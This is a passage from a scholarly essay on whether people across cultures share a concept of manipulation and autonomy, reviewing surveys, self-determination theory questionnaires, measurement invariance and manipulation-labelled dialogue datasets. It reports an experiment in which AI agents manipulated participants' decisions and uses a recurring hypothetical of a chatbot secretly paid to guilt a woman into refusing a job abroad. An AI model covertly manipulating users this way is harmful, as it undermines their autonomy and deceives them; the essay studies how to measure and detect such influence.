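For *Overstepping the boundaries of free choice*, the psychologist Magda Osman recruited 399 people online, about 100 each from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. She asked them to describe a typical situation in which they thought someone had used psychological research on the unconscious to manipulate behaviour. About 45% described marketing, 18% described research, and smaller groups described politics, the media or therapy. According to a press release from Queen Mary University of London, common marketing examples included jingles and placing goods at eye level on supermarket shelves.

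The distribution of examples did not differ significantly between the four countries (p = .18), but this is weak evidence that the countries are alike. With about 100 people in each country, the margin of error on a difference between two countries is about 14 percentage points, so Osman could easily have missed a real gap of ten points. The four countries also share a language and much of their television.

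Osman did report that more men than women in the sample gave marketing examples, and more liberals than centrists or conservatives. But her tests compared the raw counts (106 men with 72 women, and 91 liberals with 44 centrists and 16 conservatives) as if equal numbers of each group had taken part. The differences may exist only because she recruited more men and more liberals.

A later study from the same line of research, *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs* (2025), covers far more of the world, with 961 respondents of 46 nationalities living in 27 countries on six continents. Each described a personal experience of suspected unconscious manipulation, then rated how aware of it they had been, how well it had worked, how much free choice they had kept and how much it concerned them. Marketing again accounted for 45% of the experiences, research and the media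 for 11% each, politics for 3% and therapy for 2%. On the whole, respondents believed they had kept some free choice even if someone had manipulated them.

Where people lived did not reliably predict their ratings of awareness, free choice or most other things, and neither did their age, gender, religiosity, politics or education. According to the study, this suggests "near universally shared beliefs" about unconscious manipulation. That conclusion is too strong for a sample that averages 36 people per country, which would give a margin of error of about 23 points on the difference between two countries' shares of marketing examples. Pooling countries into regions gives more precision but hides differences within each region.

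The respondents also never judged the same case. Suppose a woman in Warsaw remembers a perfume advertisement and a man in Nairobi remembers a hypnotist, and both say they were somewhat aware of what was happening. Their ratings match, but we don't know whether he would call the advertisement manipulative. The type of example didn't reliably predict most of the ratings either. Perhaps people everywhere think about manipulation the same way, or perhaps individuals differ so much that neither the example nor the country predicts their answers.

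Both studies asked specifically about unconscious manipulation, so they can't show whether people think manipulation has to be hidden. Someone who considers her mother's guilt trips the clearest case of manipulation would have had little reason to mention them. The question may also have reminded people of well-known stories. Of the 106 people in the four-country study who mentioned advertising, 45% referred to subliminal messages or something similar. Osman suggests that such examples come easily to mind because people have associated advertising with unconscious manipulation since the 1950s. In the press release, she calls subliminal advertising's power over consumers a myth.

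Even people who give the same example of manipulation may have different criteria. One shopper may think a supermarket manipulates her by spreading the smell of fresh bread because she doesn't notice its effect on her. Another may notice the effect but still call it manipulation because it makes him spend money on food he doesn't need. They would disagree about whether it was still manipulation if the supermarket put up a sign explaining the smell.

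### Feeling manipulated and feeling free

Ienca's definition requires manipulation to violate autonomy, so one might expect people who feel more manipulated to feel less free. Osman tested a version of this idea with 198 people from the same four countries. They rated 16 of the volunteered examples from 0 to 10 on how far the method worked unconsciously and how far the resulting behaviour was a free choice. The two ratings were unrelated, and neither differed significantly by country. Osman then repeated the experiment with 100 people in the United Kingdom and found a weak negative relationship between the ratings.

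The type of influence mattered more. The first group rated unconscious influence about two points higher than free choice for therapy, where the examples involved hypnosis, but 1.2 points lower than free choice for political campaigns. Her findings for marketing are hard to use because she describes them inconsistently and they didn't replicate.

In *Free Will*, an article republished by Neuroscience News, Osman describes eight further studies, in which 1,230 people rated scenarios based on the examples from the four-country study. They gave over 14,000 ratings each of manipulation and free choice, and in most of the studies the two were again unrelated. Osman suggests that people may doubt that the methods work on them, or may not care if an advertisement steers them to one cheap toothpaste over another. The more vividly people imagined someone manipulating them, the more they thought it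 reduced their freedom.

These results don't refute a definition like Ienca's. Someone who thinks an advertisement failed to influence her can consistently call it attempted manipulation and say she chose freely. Respondents may also call a choice free when philosophers wouldn't call it autonomous, since a person can freely choose to buy something and later feel that the wish to buy it was never really hers. Murray and Lombrozo (2017) call for more fine-grained questions about which features of manipulation people think undermine free will. Without the answers, we can't tell whether Osman's respondents reject the link between manipulation and lost autonomy or just think marketing is a weak form of manipulation.

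The wording of a question can change the answers considerably. *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness* reports three studies with 222, 377 and 283 people. Respondents asked about manipulation in general suspected it most in research and therapy, while those asked about their own experiences suspected it most in the media and marketing. Age, gender, education, politics and religiosity made no substantial difference. A translator who made the question slightly more personal in one language could therefore produce what looks like a cultural difference.

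### Reasons and shared outlook

Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018), in *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, came closer to testing what makes an influence seem manipulative. They asked Americans to imagine that someone had swayed them against re-electing their mayor. Each participant read one of four versions, which varied whether the person gave reasons and whether that person was a close friend who shared the participant's worldview or an acquaintance whose worldview was unknown. Other participants read about an app that got them to eat more healthily. The app either sent text messages with reasons or flashed subliminal images of healthy food, and it came from a health centre whose mission either matched the participant's interests or was unknown to them.

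Participants rated how manipulative the influence was from 1 to 100. Giving reasons lowered the rating by about 18 points among the 403 people who read about the mayor, and by about 22 points among the 428 who read about the app. A source with a shared outlook lowered it by about 15 points in the mayor story and 18 in the app story. The app story doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because only the version without reasons used subliminal images. The mayor story is better evidence of that effect, because the friend or acquaintance acted openly whether or not they gave reasons.

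Another experiment, with 382 people, tested the effects of familiarity and shared worldview separately. Sharing the participant's worldview lowered the rating by about 13 points, while familiarity alone lowered it by about 5.

The effect of reasons fits the philosophical idea that manipulation works by means other than good reasons. The effect of a shared outlook, which few philosophical definitions predict, makes it harder to compare ratings between countries. If Americans are more likely than Indonesians to assume that an American chatbot company shares their values, they may rate the same conversation with its chatbot as less manipulative, even though both groups mean the same thing by the word.

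Niker and colleagues also measured how individualistic or communitarian each participant was. They expected communitarians to make more allowance for a source that shared their outlook, but found no such difference. This is slight evidence against the assumption that individualism explains how people judge influence. It is weaker evidence about other countries, because all the participants were American, and even a communitarian American may have grown up with a different idea of what families may ask of their members than people elsewhere. The researchers think these attitudes probably vary across cultures and leave the question to future studies.

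### Why approval is a different question

Surveys about nudges have covered more countries. Cass Sunstein, Lucia Reisch and Julius Rauber asked people in a range of countries whether they approved of particular nudges, and generally found majority support. This might mean that most people in those countries don't consider the nudges manipulative.

People can approve of an influence for reasons that have nothing to do with how it works. A man who wants his neighbours to stop smoking may approve of a frightening warning label and also think it manipulates smokers. Niker and colleagues cite research on "partisan nudge bias", in which people judge a nudge partly by whether they support its goal. High approval in a country may therefore mean that many people there like the policy or trust the government, rather than that they think the influence isn't manipulative.

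In the healthy eating experiment, participants found subliminal images from a health centre that shared their interests less objectionable, and more welcome, than reasoned messages from a centre they knew nothing about. But they did not find the images less manipulative. Niker and colleagues combine the three ratings into one idea of "undue" influence because the ratings are strongly correlated. However, the correlation between "objectionable" and "manipulative" was only 0.62 in one story and 0.55 in the other, so well over half of the variation in either rating is unexplained by the other. Some of that is noise, since each rating came from a single question. The rest suggests that people don't use "manipulative" just to mean influence they object to, which counts somewhat against a moralised definition.

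Still, people's approval of a nudge is related to how manipulative they consider it. Niker and colleagues report earlier findings that people prefer open nudges to covert ones, and nudges that appeal to deliberation to those that rely on quick, automatic thinking. In both cases, people preferred the nudges they considered less manipulative. Researchers could learn much more from the international surveys if they also asked respondents whether each nudge is manipulative.

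Research on lying raises a similar issue about moral weight. Kang Lee and his colleagues asked Chinese and Canadian children about a child who does a good deed and then denies it. The Chinese children tended to judge the denial less harshly, in keeping with a norm of modesty. People can agree that the child said something false but disagree about whether it was wrong. If manipulation is like this, people in two countries could call the same conversations manipulative and still want different laws about them.

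### The criteria people apply

Fabiën Dekker's master's thesis, *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication* (2024), directly tested several philosophical criteria for manipulation. In the study, 100 Dutch people judged an invented campaign that used social norms to get households to change how they used energy. Some read that the campaign came from the government, and others that it came from an energy supplier. Respondents rated how far the campaign bypassed their reason, concealed its influence, tricked them and showed indifference to giving them reasons.

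People who thought that the campaign bypassed reason or was indifferent to reasons tended to find it manipulative. Ratings of covertness and trickery didn't predict how manipulative people found it, but respondents often mentioned trickery and concealment when they described manipulation in their own words. The criteria they stated therefore differed in part from those that predicted their judgements. Researchers who collected only definitions or only ratings would have reached opposite conclusions about how much hidden influence mattered to these people.

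The results give some support to Klenk's definition, which treats indifference to revealing reasons as the defining feature of manipulation. Klenk co-supervised the thesis, so an independent replication would be useful. The evidence is mixed, because respondents found a campaign that gave no reasons for its goal more indifferent but not more manipulative. The sample was small and highly educated, and Dekker measured bypassing reason with only two questions. Covertness may not have mattered because a campaign about energy use had too little to hide.

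Researchers could repeat this study in several countries fairly cheaply. They could use the tactics that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as everyday manipulation, such as guilt trips and peer pressure, since the encyclopedia acknowledges that people may disagree about some of them.

### Surveys about software and AI

Little research on AI influence has examined what people in different countries call manipulation. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) surveyed people in the United States and the United Kingdom about political campaigns that use AI to talk to voters. On seven-point scales, average acceptability was 3.63 in the United States and 3.59 in the United Kingdom, and average perceived threat to freedom was 3.61 and 3.81. Attitudes in the two countries seem similar, assuming that people use the scales in the same way. But perceived manipulation was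 not one of the study's main outcomes, and an American may think that a pushy chatbot threatens her freedom without thinking that it manipulates her.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) measures perceived manipulation. After talking with a chatbot, its 1,500 participants answered separate questions about whether they felt manipulated and whether they had noticed an attempt to persuade them. On average, they agreed slightly that their conversation partner was trying to influence their opinion (4.87 out of 7). Separating these questions makes sense because a user may recognise that a chatbot is arguing for a policy and still consider its arguments fair.

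Users' reports seem especially important for language models because, as *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) argues, a model can produce manipulative output that no designer intended. But people can report only the influence they notice. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes an experiment with 233 participants who talked to AI agents. In one comparison, 28.9% of people whose manipulative agent had a set of manipulation strategies reported signs of influence, such as a suspicion that the agent had an ulterior motive. Only 13.2% did so when the manipulative agent had no such set. If users in one country complain about manipulation less than users in another, they may be encountering or noticing less of it.

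Studies of "dark patterns", interface designs that push people into things they wouldn't otherwise do, add some evidence from outside English-speaking countries. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) mentions that many Europeans perceive recommender systems as manipulative. *Dark Patterns in Indian Quick Commerce Apps* (2026) notes that most dark-pattern research has focused on Western countries. It argues that showing users what other people are buying works especially well in India because of the country's collectivism and respect for hierarchy. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that Indians have a different concept of manipulation, because a tactic can work better on one group than another when both share the same concept. The argument also relies on Hofstede's national averages, which are a poor guide to individual users.

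A questionnaire can also leave out local tactics. *Identifying Deceptive Patterns Across Three Age Groups* (2026) describes the "linguistic dead end", which Hidaka and colleagues identified in Japanese apps. This design uses language to stop users from understanding what is on the screen. Western researchers already had categories for misleading language, so the tactic isn't wholly foreign to them. Still, a list of tactics based only on American apps might omit the one that annoys Japanese respondents most.

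### Who answers, and in what language

Osman recruited participants for the four-country study through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and Niker and colleagues used a similar service, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk participants were somewhat younger and better educated than Americans in general. Unrepresentative samples are a larger problem for comparisons between countries. People in Lagos and Lisbon who answer online surveys for pay may have more in common with each other than with older people in their own cities, so a survey of them could make the two cities look more alike than they are. But people who take paid online surveys probably resemble people who use chatbots, so they are a reasonable sample for some research on AI.

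Researchers who survey only in English reach people who already know how English speakers use "manipulation". If they translate the survey, they have to pick a word such as the Chinese *caozong*, which can suggest more control than the English word does. A difference in ratings could then come from the word alone. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking about features of a case as well as the label, such as whether the chatbot hid who was paying it, whether its advice gave the woman with the job offer a good reason to stay, and whether she would object if she knew everything. If two groups agreed on all of these features and disagreed only about the label, the translation would be the likely cause.

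### Whether intuitions vary by culture

Without a direct test, the best guide may be how people in different cultures judge other philosophical concepts. The philosopher Joshua Knobe (2021) argues in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* that their judgements are far more alike than early studies suggested. He writes that he had expected the opposite and cannot explain the similarity.

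Some of his evidence concerns odd patterns that nobody would expect to be universal. In one story, a mayor signs a contract he believes will harm people. Someone has secretly swapped it for another contract, which by coincidence also harms people. Western participants tend to say the mayor knew he would harm people. If both contracts help people instead, they tend to say he didn't know he would help them. Yuan and Kim found the same pattern in China and South Korea. Another study concerns a man whose personality changes after a brain injury. People are more likely to say he is still the same person if he becomes morally better than if he becomes worse. This difference was significant in five of six cultures, and the sixth showed a trend in the same direction.

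The story about the mayor is relevant to definitions of manipulation that depend on what the influencer knew. These definitions may not be as neutral as they look, because people may be more willing to say that an employer knew its chatbot was exploiting a woman's guilt if she ends up miserable. If Knobe is right, people in many countries would do this, so a researcher would get consistent answers across cultures even though moral judgement had influenced all of them.

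Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich replied to an earlier paper by Knobe by reviewing many studies in which demographic groups did differ. In his response, *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe accepts that the differences exist but denies that they are the most important result, because even in many of those studies people from different groups show surprisingly similar patterns. Both sides can be right about the same data, since an effect can have the same direction in every group and still vary in size.

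How much differences between countries matter for research on manipulation depends on what the researcher needs. Suppose that learning about a secret sponsor raises the share of people who call some advice manipulative from 20% to 60% in one country, and from 10% to 45% in another. Knobe could fairly say that the pattern is robust, because secrecy matters in both places, and this would be enough to justify including secrecy in a definition. But a researcher who counts advice as manipulative when most people say it is would count this advice only in the first country, so the differences that Machery and Stich emphasise would decide the result.

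Knobe's evidence is also more reassuring about some parts of manipulation than others, because much of it concerns abstract questions about knowledge, intention and identity. These bear on whether an influencer hid something or meant to, but less on whether guilt is fitting or what children owe their parents. Practical moral judgements may vary more across cultures, as suggested by the different responses of Tibetan monks and Americans to the runaway trolley problem.

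Stable intuitions wouldn't guarantee an agreed definition. Knobe reanalysed a large cross-cultural study that asked whether people could have free will in a universe where earlier events determine everything. Overall, 47% of participants said yes and 53% said no. He points out that people everywhere might be divided in much the same way, because the question gives them conflicting intuitions. The open service's appeal to family guilt could divide readers in the same way. If half the readers in Seoul and half in Chicago called it manipulation, researchers would find no cultural difference, but they still couldn't say whether the conversation was manipulative in either city.

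## Psychological measures of autonomy and whether their scores can be compared

Researchers may never have asked people in different countries to judge the same cases of manipulation, but they have often asked them about autonomy in questionnaires. If manipulation violates autonomy, as Ienca's definition requires, researchers could ask users in different countries how autonomous they felt while talking to a chatbot and compare the scores. This would work only if people in different countries mean the same thing by their answers and can feel a violation of their autonomy.

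### Acting willingly

Most of these questionnaires come from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. In *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits* (2000), they hold that people have innate psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness, or closeness to others. In their theory, a person acts autonomously if she acts willingly and endorses what she does. The opposite is heteronomy, which Beyers, Soenens and Vansteenkiste (2024) describe as a feeling of pressure or inner conflict.

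Deci and Ryan's *Facilitating Optimal Motivation and Psychological Well-Being Across Life's Domains* (2008) distinguishes autonomy, which means acting volitionally, from independence, which means not relying on other people. A daughter who studies accounting because her parents asked her to, and who trusts their judgement, depends on them but acts autonomously. Another who rents her own flat because her friends make fun of anyone who lives at home is independent but not autonomous. *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2014) cites studies of adolescents in Belgium, China and Greece that measured who made a decision separately from how willingly the adolescent went along with it.

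Psychologists often measure autonomy by asking people why they do something. The woman whom a chatbot talked out of a job abroad might give four kinds of reason for staying:

- her parents would stop supporting her if she left (external);
- she would feel guilty (introjected);
- looking after her parents is important to her (identified);
- she has thought it over and fully chosen to stay (integrated).

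She rates how much each reason applies to her, and researchers combine the ratings into an index of relative autonomy. A common version multiplies the four ratings by −2, −1, +1 and +2 and adds the results. Guilt therefore lowers her score, whether or not she has an obligation to her parents.

### Tests in several countries

Chirkov, Ryan, Kim and Kaplan used this method in *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (2003) to find out whether people could follow individualist and collectivist customs willingly or unwillingly. The 559 participants came from South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. They gave their reasons for 24 practices, some of which treat people as equals, while others involve competition or self-sacrifice. *Culture, Personal Autonomy and Individualism* (Chirkov, 2008) gives the average relative autonomy in each country.

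| Example of the type of practice | South Korea | Russia | Turkey | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivating a personal identity | 5.48 | 5.18 | 5.41 | 4.62 |
| Keeping harmony in one's group | 4.47 | 4.13 | 5.44 | 3.65 |
| Working in competition with others | 1.78 | 2.80 | 3.81 | 0.69 |
| Sacrificing self-interest for the group | 1.17 | 2.87 | 2.30 | −0.71 |

The Korean students reported more autonomy than the Americans did in practices like cultivating a personal identity, which supports the distinction between autonomy and individualism. In every country, people with higher relative autonomy also reported greater well-being. But all the participants were students, and the 94 Turks came from a single university.

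Chirkov also reviews research on autonomy support, which includes respecting a child's opinions and letting her make choices. Chirkov and Ryan (2001) surveyed 264 high school students in Russia and the United States. The Russians saw their parents and teachers as more controlling than the Americans did, but support from parents predicted well-being in both countries. The standardised coefficient was 0.39, meaning well-being was about 0.39 standard deviations higher for each extra standard deviation of support. In a later study, the coefficients for parents were 0.36 in Brazil and 0.35 in Canada. Chirkov says these results "unequivocally" support the theory, which is too strong, because support from teachers didn't significantly predict well-being in the Russian and American study.

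Chen and colleagues tested the theory with 1,051 university students in the United States, China, Belgium and Peru. Their questionnaire has 24 statements about the three needs, such as "I feel my choices express who I really am", which people rate from 1 to 5. People who felt more autonomous were more satisfied with their lives (a coefficient of 0.42 with the other two needs held constant) and had more energy (0.19). People who felt that their autonomy was frustrated reported more depressive symptoms (0.26). None of these relationships differed significantly between the countries. Students who had little desire for more autonomy seemed to benefit from it about as much as those who strongly wanted it.

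These results suggest that volition goes with well-being in a range of countries, but not that the relationship is equally strong in all of them. The main test used half the sample, or about 130 people per country, so it could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 between two countries' correlations. Chen and colleagues also cite research by Oishi and colleagues in which satisfaction with oneself and one's autonomy predicted life satisfaction more strongly in individualist countries. The students answered every question at one time, so the relationship may exist partly because being happy made some of them feel free.

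### Choices made by someone else

The best-known challenge to the theory is an experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 1999. According to Stanford Magazine's *Planet Cardinal*, they divided Asian American and Anglo American children, aged seven to nine, into three groups. Children in the first group chose their own learning activity, those in the second did one their mothers had chosen, and those in the third did one a stranger had chosen. Bao and Lam (2008) report that the Anglo American children were more motivated when they chose for themselves, while the Asian American children were more motivated when their mothers or classmates chose for them.

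Iyengar and Lepper explained this with a theory by Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama, who argued in 1991 that people in the West tend to see themselves as unique and separate individuals, while people in many other cultures see their relationships as part of who they are. A girl who sees herself in this second way may not experience her mother's choice as coming from outside. In *What Drives Whom?*, Hernandez and Iyengar extend this idea to agency, which they think people can experience as belonging to a group.

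If Markus and Kitayama are right, a questionnaire about "my" choices may measure different things in different places. In *Let your preference be your guide*, Savani, Markus and Conner (2008) found across six experiments that middle-class Indians' choices followed their personal preferences less closely than North Americans' choices did. One of Chen and colleagues' statements is "I feel that my decisions reflect what I really want". An Indian student who happily buys the coat her mother likes might disagree with this statement even though nobody pressured her.

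Self-determination theorists can reply that the experiment varied who chose the activity, and a child can willingly do what someone else has chosen. Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008) found in a meta-analysis of 41 studies that choice usually increases motivation. But Deci and Ryan argue that children may internalise the wishes of people they are close to, so that these wishes feel like their own. Bao and Lam's research partly supports this, since freedom of choice mattered less to the Chinese children they studied when the child was emotionally close to the adult who chose for her.

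The danger is that this reply can explain any result. If the Asian American children had lost interest in the activities their mothers chose, the theory could have explained that too, as an effect of pressure. To test the theory properly, researchers have to record who chose the activity and also ask the children how willingly they worked.

*What Counts as a Choice?*, a later paper by Savani and colleagues, reported that Americans are more likely than Indians to see actions as choices. FORRT, an organisation that keeps records of replications, lists five attempts to repeat or reproduce that study. Three failed, one had mixed results and one succeeded. These results are a reason for caution about how much attitudes to choice vary between countries, although the attempts didn't test Iyengar and Lepper's experiment.

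Attitudes to choice may also vary within a country. *When Choice Does Not Equal Freedom* (Stephens, Fryberg and Markus, 2010) argues that working-class Americans often learn to regard adjusting to others as good conduct, and that choice works differently for them than for middle-class Americans.

### Closeness as a separate axis

The Turkish psychologist Çiğdem Kağıtçıbaşı thought that discussions of independence had treated two questions as one: whether a person governs herself or others govern her, and how close she is to other people. In her model, these are separate axes, so there are four combinations. The woman with the job offer could illustrate them.

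| | Close to others | Separate from others |
|---|---|---|
| **Governs herself** | She stays because she wants to live near her parents | She leaves because she wants a life of her own |
| **Governed by others** | She stays because she doesn't dare disobey her parents | She leaves because her family orders her to earn money abroad, and she loses touch with them |

A researcher who turned Markus and Kitayama's contrast into a single scale, with the daughters who stay at one end and those who leave at the other, would count both daughters who stay as lacking autonomy, including the one who is glad to be there. With Kağıtçıbaşı's model, she would need two scores for each woman, one for autonomy and one for closeness to others. Under this model, a chatbot could undermine a user's autonomy while bringing her closer to her family, or isolate her from her family without making her feel controlled.

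### What equal scores require

To compare questionnaire scores between groups, researchers need measurement invariance, which means that the same score stands for the same thing in each group. They usually test it in three steps, using a simple model of how people answer:

answer = intercept + loading × autonomy + noise

A question's loading is how much a person's answer rises when her autonomy rises by one unit. Its intercept is the answer expected from someone at zero on the autonomy scale, where zero can be any agreed reference point.

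1. **Same structure.** The same questions have to belong together in each group. If a question about daily obligations went with autonomy in Belgium but with loneliness in Peru, the totals would measure different things.
2. **Same loadings.** A one-unit rise in autonomy has to change the answer to a given question by the same amount in each group. Researchers can then compare how strongly autonomy is related to something else, such as well-being.
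3. **Same intercepts.** People with equal autonomy have to give the same answer on average, whichever group they belong to. Only then can researchers compare the groups' average scores.

Suppose two groups of users rate how free they feel on a scale from 1 to 5. Let autonomy be 0 for users who feel neutral, 1 for those who feel fairly free and 2 for those who feel completely free, and suppose it averages 1 in both groups. People in group A use the whole scale, so their answer is 3 + 1 × autonomy, and they average 4. People in group B avoid extreme answers and mark only 4 even when they feel completely free. Their answer is 3 + 0.5 × autonomy, so they average 3.5. A researcher might conclude that group B has less autonomy, though the groups feel equally free.

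If group B avoids extreme answers on only some questions, perhaps the strongly worded ones, the loadings differ from one question to another and the test at step 2 can detect it. But if the group avoids extreme answers on every question, its answers look exactly like those of people who use the whole scale and have feelings half as strong. Such answers can pass all three tests, because the tests compare the questions with one another and not with an outside standard.

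Establishing invariance takes a lot of work, and Chen and colleagues took more care over it than many researchers. In their first study, answers to three questions about autonomy were fairly consistent with one another among Belgians (a reliability of 0.69, where 1 is perfect) but much less so among Chinese students (0.47). For the second study, they wrote and collected 42 statements and checked whether each worked the same way in all four countries. "I feel free to do things my own way" and "I feel like I have a real say in the things I do" didn't fit the Chinese data. Chen and colleagues removed both statements and suggest that the Chinese wording may imply independence.

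This made the questionnaire more comparable across the four groups, but it also limited the final version to the part of autonomy on which they already agreed. Some people may see doing things their own way as central to autonomy.

The loadings of the final 24 statements didn't differ significantly between the countries, which justifies comparing the links between autonomy and well-being. Chen and colleagues don't report testing whether the intercepts were equal. American students averaged 3.85 for autonomy and Chinese students 3.42. This gap is slightly smaller than the one in the invented example, so we can't conclude from it that the Chinese students felt less free. The Chinese students also reported more frustrated autonomy than the Americans (2.80 compared with 2.62), but the same pattern would appear if they avoided extreme answers, since that would move both their scores towards 3.

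Avoiding extreme answers can't explain every difference in scores. In the 2003 study, it would have pulled the Korean students' relative autonomy scores towards zero, yet they scored higher than the Americans on all four types of practice. Chirkov reports that the scales were invariant but doesn't say which of the three steps they passed, so it is unclear whether the Koreans really felt freer.

### Anchoring vignettes

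One partial remedy is to give everyone the same outside standard. With anchoring vignettes, people rate themselves and also several invented characters, and researchers use the ratings of the characters to work out how each person uses the scale. For example:

*Lina's mother suggested that she study nursing. Lina thought about it for a few weeks, liked the idea and enrolled. She feels that the decision was hers.*

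Suppose Lina's autonomy is 1 on the scale above. Group A gives her a 4 and group B gives her a 3.5, the same as their average ratings of themselves. Both groups therefore see themselves as about as free as Lina, and the apparent difference between them disappears.

Gary King and colleagues popularized the method in 2004 with a survey about political influence. Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for how each group rated the same fictional characters.

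The method assumes that people apply the same standard to themselves as to the characters, which they may not do if modesty makes them mark down only themselves. It also assumes that people agree on how much autonomy each character has, which is harder to achieve than agreement about, say, physical health. Without the last sentence of the vignette, some readers might think that Lina was following sensible advice and others that she had given in to her mother. Their ratings would then differ because of their ideas about mothers, and correcting for that difference would introduce a new error. Vignettes about autonomy should therefore describe what a character feels, and researchers should check in interviews that readers understand the description the same way.

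### Felt autonomy in research on AI

Software designers have used self-determination theory for years. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on how AI affects people's sense of self, describes research that uses the theory to judge whether technologies support well-being. It also lists agency and autonomy among four areas of ethical risk. In 2018, Dorian Peters, Rafael Calvo and Ryan adapted questionnaires about the three needs for research on technology.

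Few studies, if any, seem to have tested whether such questionnaires are invariant among AI users in different countries. The ratings of perceived threat to freedom in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* come close to measuring felt autonomy. But the 0.2-point gap between the American and British ratings is meaningful only if the intercepts are equal in the two countries. A difference in how Americans and Britons use the scale would be enough to produce that gap, even if the difference were much smaller than the one between groups A and B.

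Researchers can't rely on Chen and colleagues' tests alone, because the statements in them are about life in general, such as "My daily activities feel like a chain of obligations". A version about a chatbot would need different wording, which could create new translation problems. People may also differ in whether they think software can pressure them at all. A user who regards her companion app as a friend could feel controlled by its reproaches, while one who regards it as a toy could find them funny. That may be a real difference in how the app affects them, so researchers shouldn't correct for it as if the two users were only using the scale differently.

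### Manipulation that feels like freedom

A more basic problem is that even comparable scores could miss the most effective manipulation, because people don't feel manipulated by it. The woman may turn down the job without learning that a local employer paid for the chatbot's advice, and she may truthfully say that her decision reflects what she really wants. Her score for felt autonomy would be high, although on most accounts the employer violated her autonomy. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, too, most of the people who talked to manipulative agents reported no signs of influence.

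The index of relative autonomy could even rise as the influence grows stronger. Suppose that after her first conversation the woman rates her four reasons for staying, from external to integrated, as 1, 4, 3 and 2 out of 5. Guilt is her main reason, and her index is −2 − 4 + 3 + 4 = 1. The chatbot then tells her every evening for six months that good daughters stay. Staying now feels important to her and she rarely feels guilty, so her ratings are 1, 2, 5 and 4, and her index is −2 − 2 + 5 + 8 = 9. A parent who patiently explained why family matters could produce the same change, and a researcher could not tell the two cases apart from the scores alone.

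Low scores can also be misleading, because people can feel pressured without being manipulated. In Barnhill's example, an embezzler returns the money out of guilt. She would score low on relative autonomy, but Barnhill doesn't think the embezzler's father manipulated her. A patient may also feel pressured by a doctor who gives him accurate but frightening news.

Defenders of the theory could answer that autonomy involves more than feeling free. Chirkov describes integrated reasons as ones that a person has "thoughtfully considered and fully chosen", and it is hard to consider a decision thoroughly without knowing that someone has paid to influence it. This is a good defense of the theory but not of the questionnaire, because people can't report facts that someone has hidden from them.

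Measures of felt autonomy are more useful for detecting pressure that people notice. If users of a companion app say they keep talking to it only because they would feel guilty if they stopped, the app's designers should worry, even if the app hides nothing. A scale of volition can detect this kind of pressure, which a search for hidden goals would miss.

When influence is hidden, researchers could measure felt autonomy twice by asking the woman how freely she decided, telling her about the employer, and asking again. A fall in her score would suggest that she had felt free partly because she didn't know who was influencing her. Some people might lower their scores after any unwelcome news, so another group should learn something annoying but irrelevant, such as that the company had been fined for late tax returns. The woman's second answer could also reflect six months of talks about good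 daughters, and informed endorsement has the same problem as a test of manipulation.

Measuring twice also makes countries somewhat easier to compare. If people in one country always mark half a point lower than people in another, the habit affects both answers and cancels out when researchers subtract. A habit of avoiding the ends of the scale doesn't cancel out, because it changes some answers more than others. If the news about the employer takes users from feeling completely free to feeling neutral, group A's answers fall from 5 to 3 and group B's only from 4 to 3. A researcher who compared the falls would wrongly conclude that the news mattered half as much to group B.

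## Labelled datasets and disagreement among the people who label them

Users can't report influence they didn't notice, but someone reading the conversation afterwards might spot it. So researchers also ask annotators to label dialogues as manipulative or not. They use the labels to train software that detects manipulation, or to test how well a language model detects it. Anyone who uses such a detector in another country also adopts the annotators' idea of manipulation.

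### From a definition to a detector

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of 4,000 dialogues from English-language film scripts, and several later teams have borrowed its method. It defines manipulation as using language to influence or control someone's state of mind for the manipulator's own benefit. Read literally, this definition covers a job applicant who impresses an employer by describing her real achievements. Annotators therefore have to narrow it, and they will probably do so by their own sense of what is normal.

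The guidelines also list 11 techniques and five vulnerabilities. One technique, "persuasion or seduction", includes logical reasoning that makes people lower their defences, so the list doesn't clearly exclude rational persuasion. One vulnerability, "over-responsibility", includes taking on undue blame. To apply this label to the woman whom a chatbot talked out of a job abroad, an annotator has to decide how much responsibility a daughter should feel. Akbulut and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an appeal to guilt as making someone feel that they have done wrong, whether or not the guilt is warranted.

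Manipulation is rare in ordinary conversation, so Wang and colleagues chose dialogues by searching the scripts for 175 phrases, such as "you are too sensitive" and "you would do it if you love me". They took these from websites they found by googling "phrases manipulative people use". They also trained a classifier on 1,378 dialogues that GPT-4 had called manipulative, after rejecting 914 of GPT-4's verdicts themselves. The dataset therefore favours the kinds of manipulation that English-speaking advice writers and the researchers already recognised. If a character praised a neighbour's scarf to be given it, the scene probably wouldn't reach the annotators.

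Three annotators then labelled each dialogue. They came from a pool of 17 college students, all native or fluent English speakers and some born outside the United States. Some students reported that long sessions made them too quick to see manipulation.

Wang and colleagues merged the answers in two ways. The larger version of the dataset labels all 4,000 dialogues by majority vote, and the smaller one keeps only the 2,915 on which all three student annotators agreed. They disagreed on the other 1,085, or 27%.

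In the last step, researchers compare a model's answers with the merged labels. After seeing three examples, GPT-4 Turbo matched 72% of the labels in the unanimous version and 67% in the majority version. This accuracy score measures agreement with a panel of students, and it is higher when researchers leave out the dialogues the panel disagreed on.

### Agreement beyond chance

If two annotators guessed whether each of ten dialogues was manipulative, they would probably still agree on some of them. Researchers correct for this chance agreement with a statistic called kappa.

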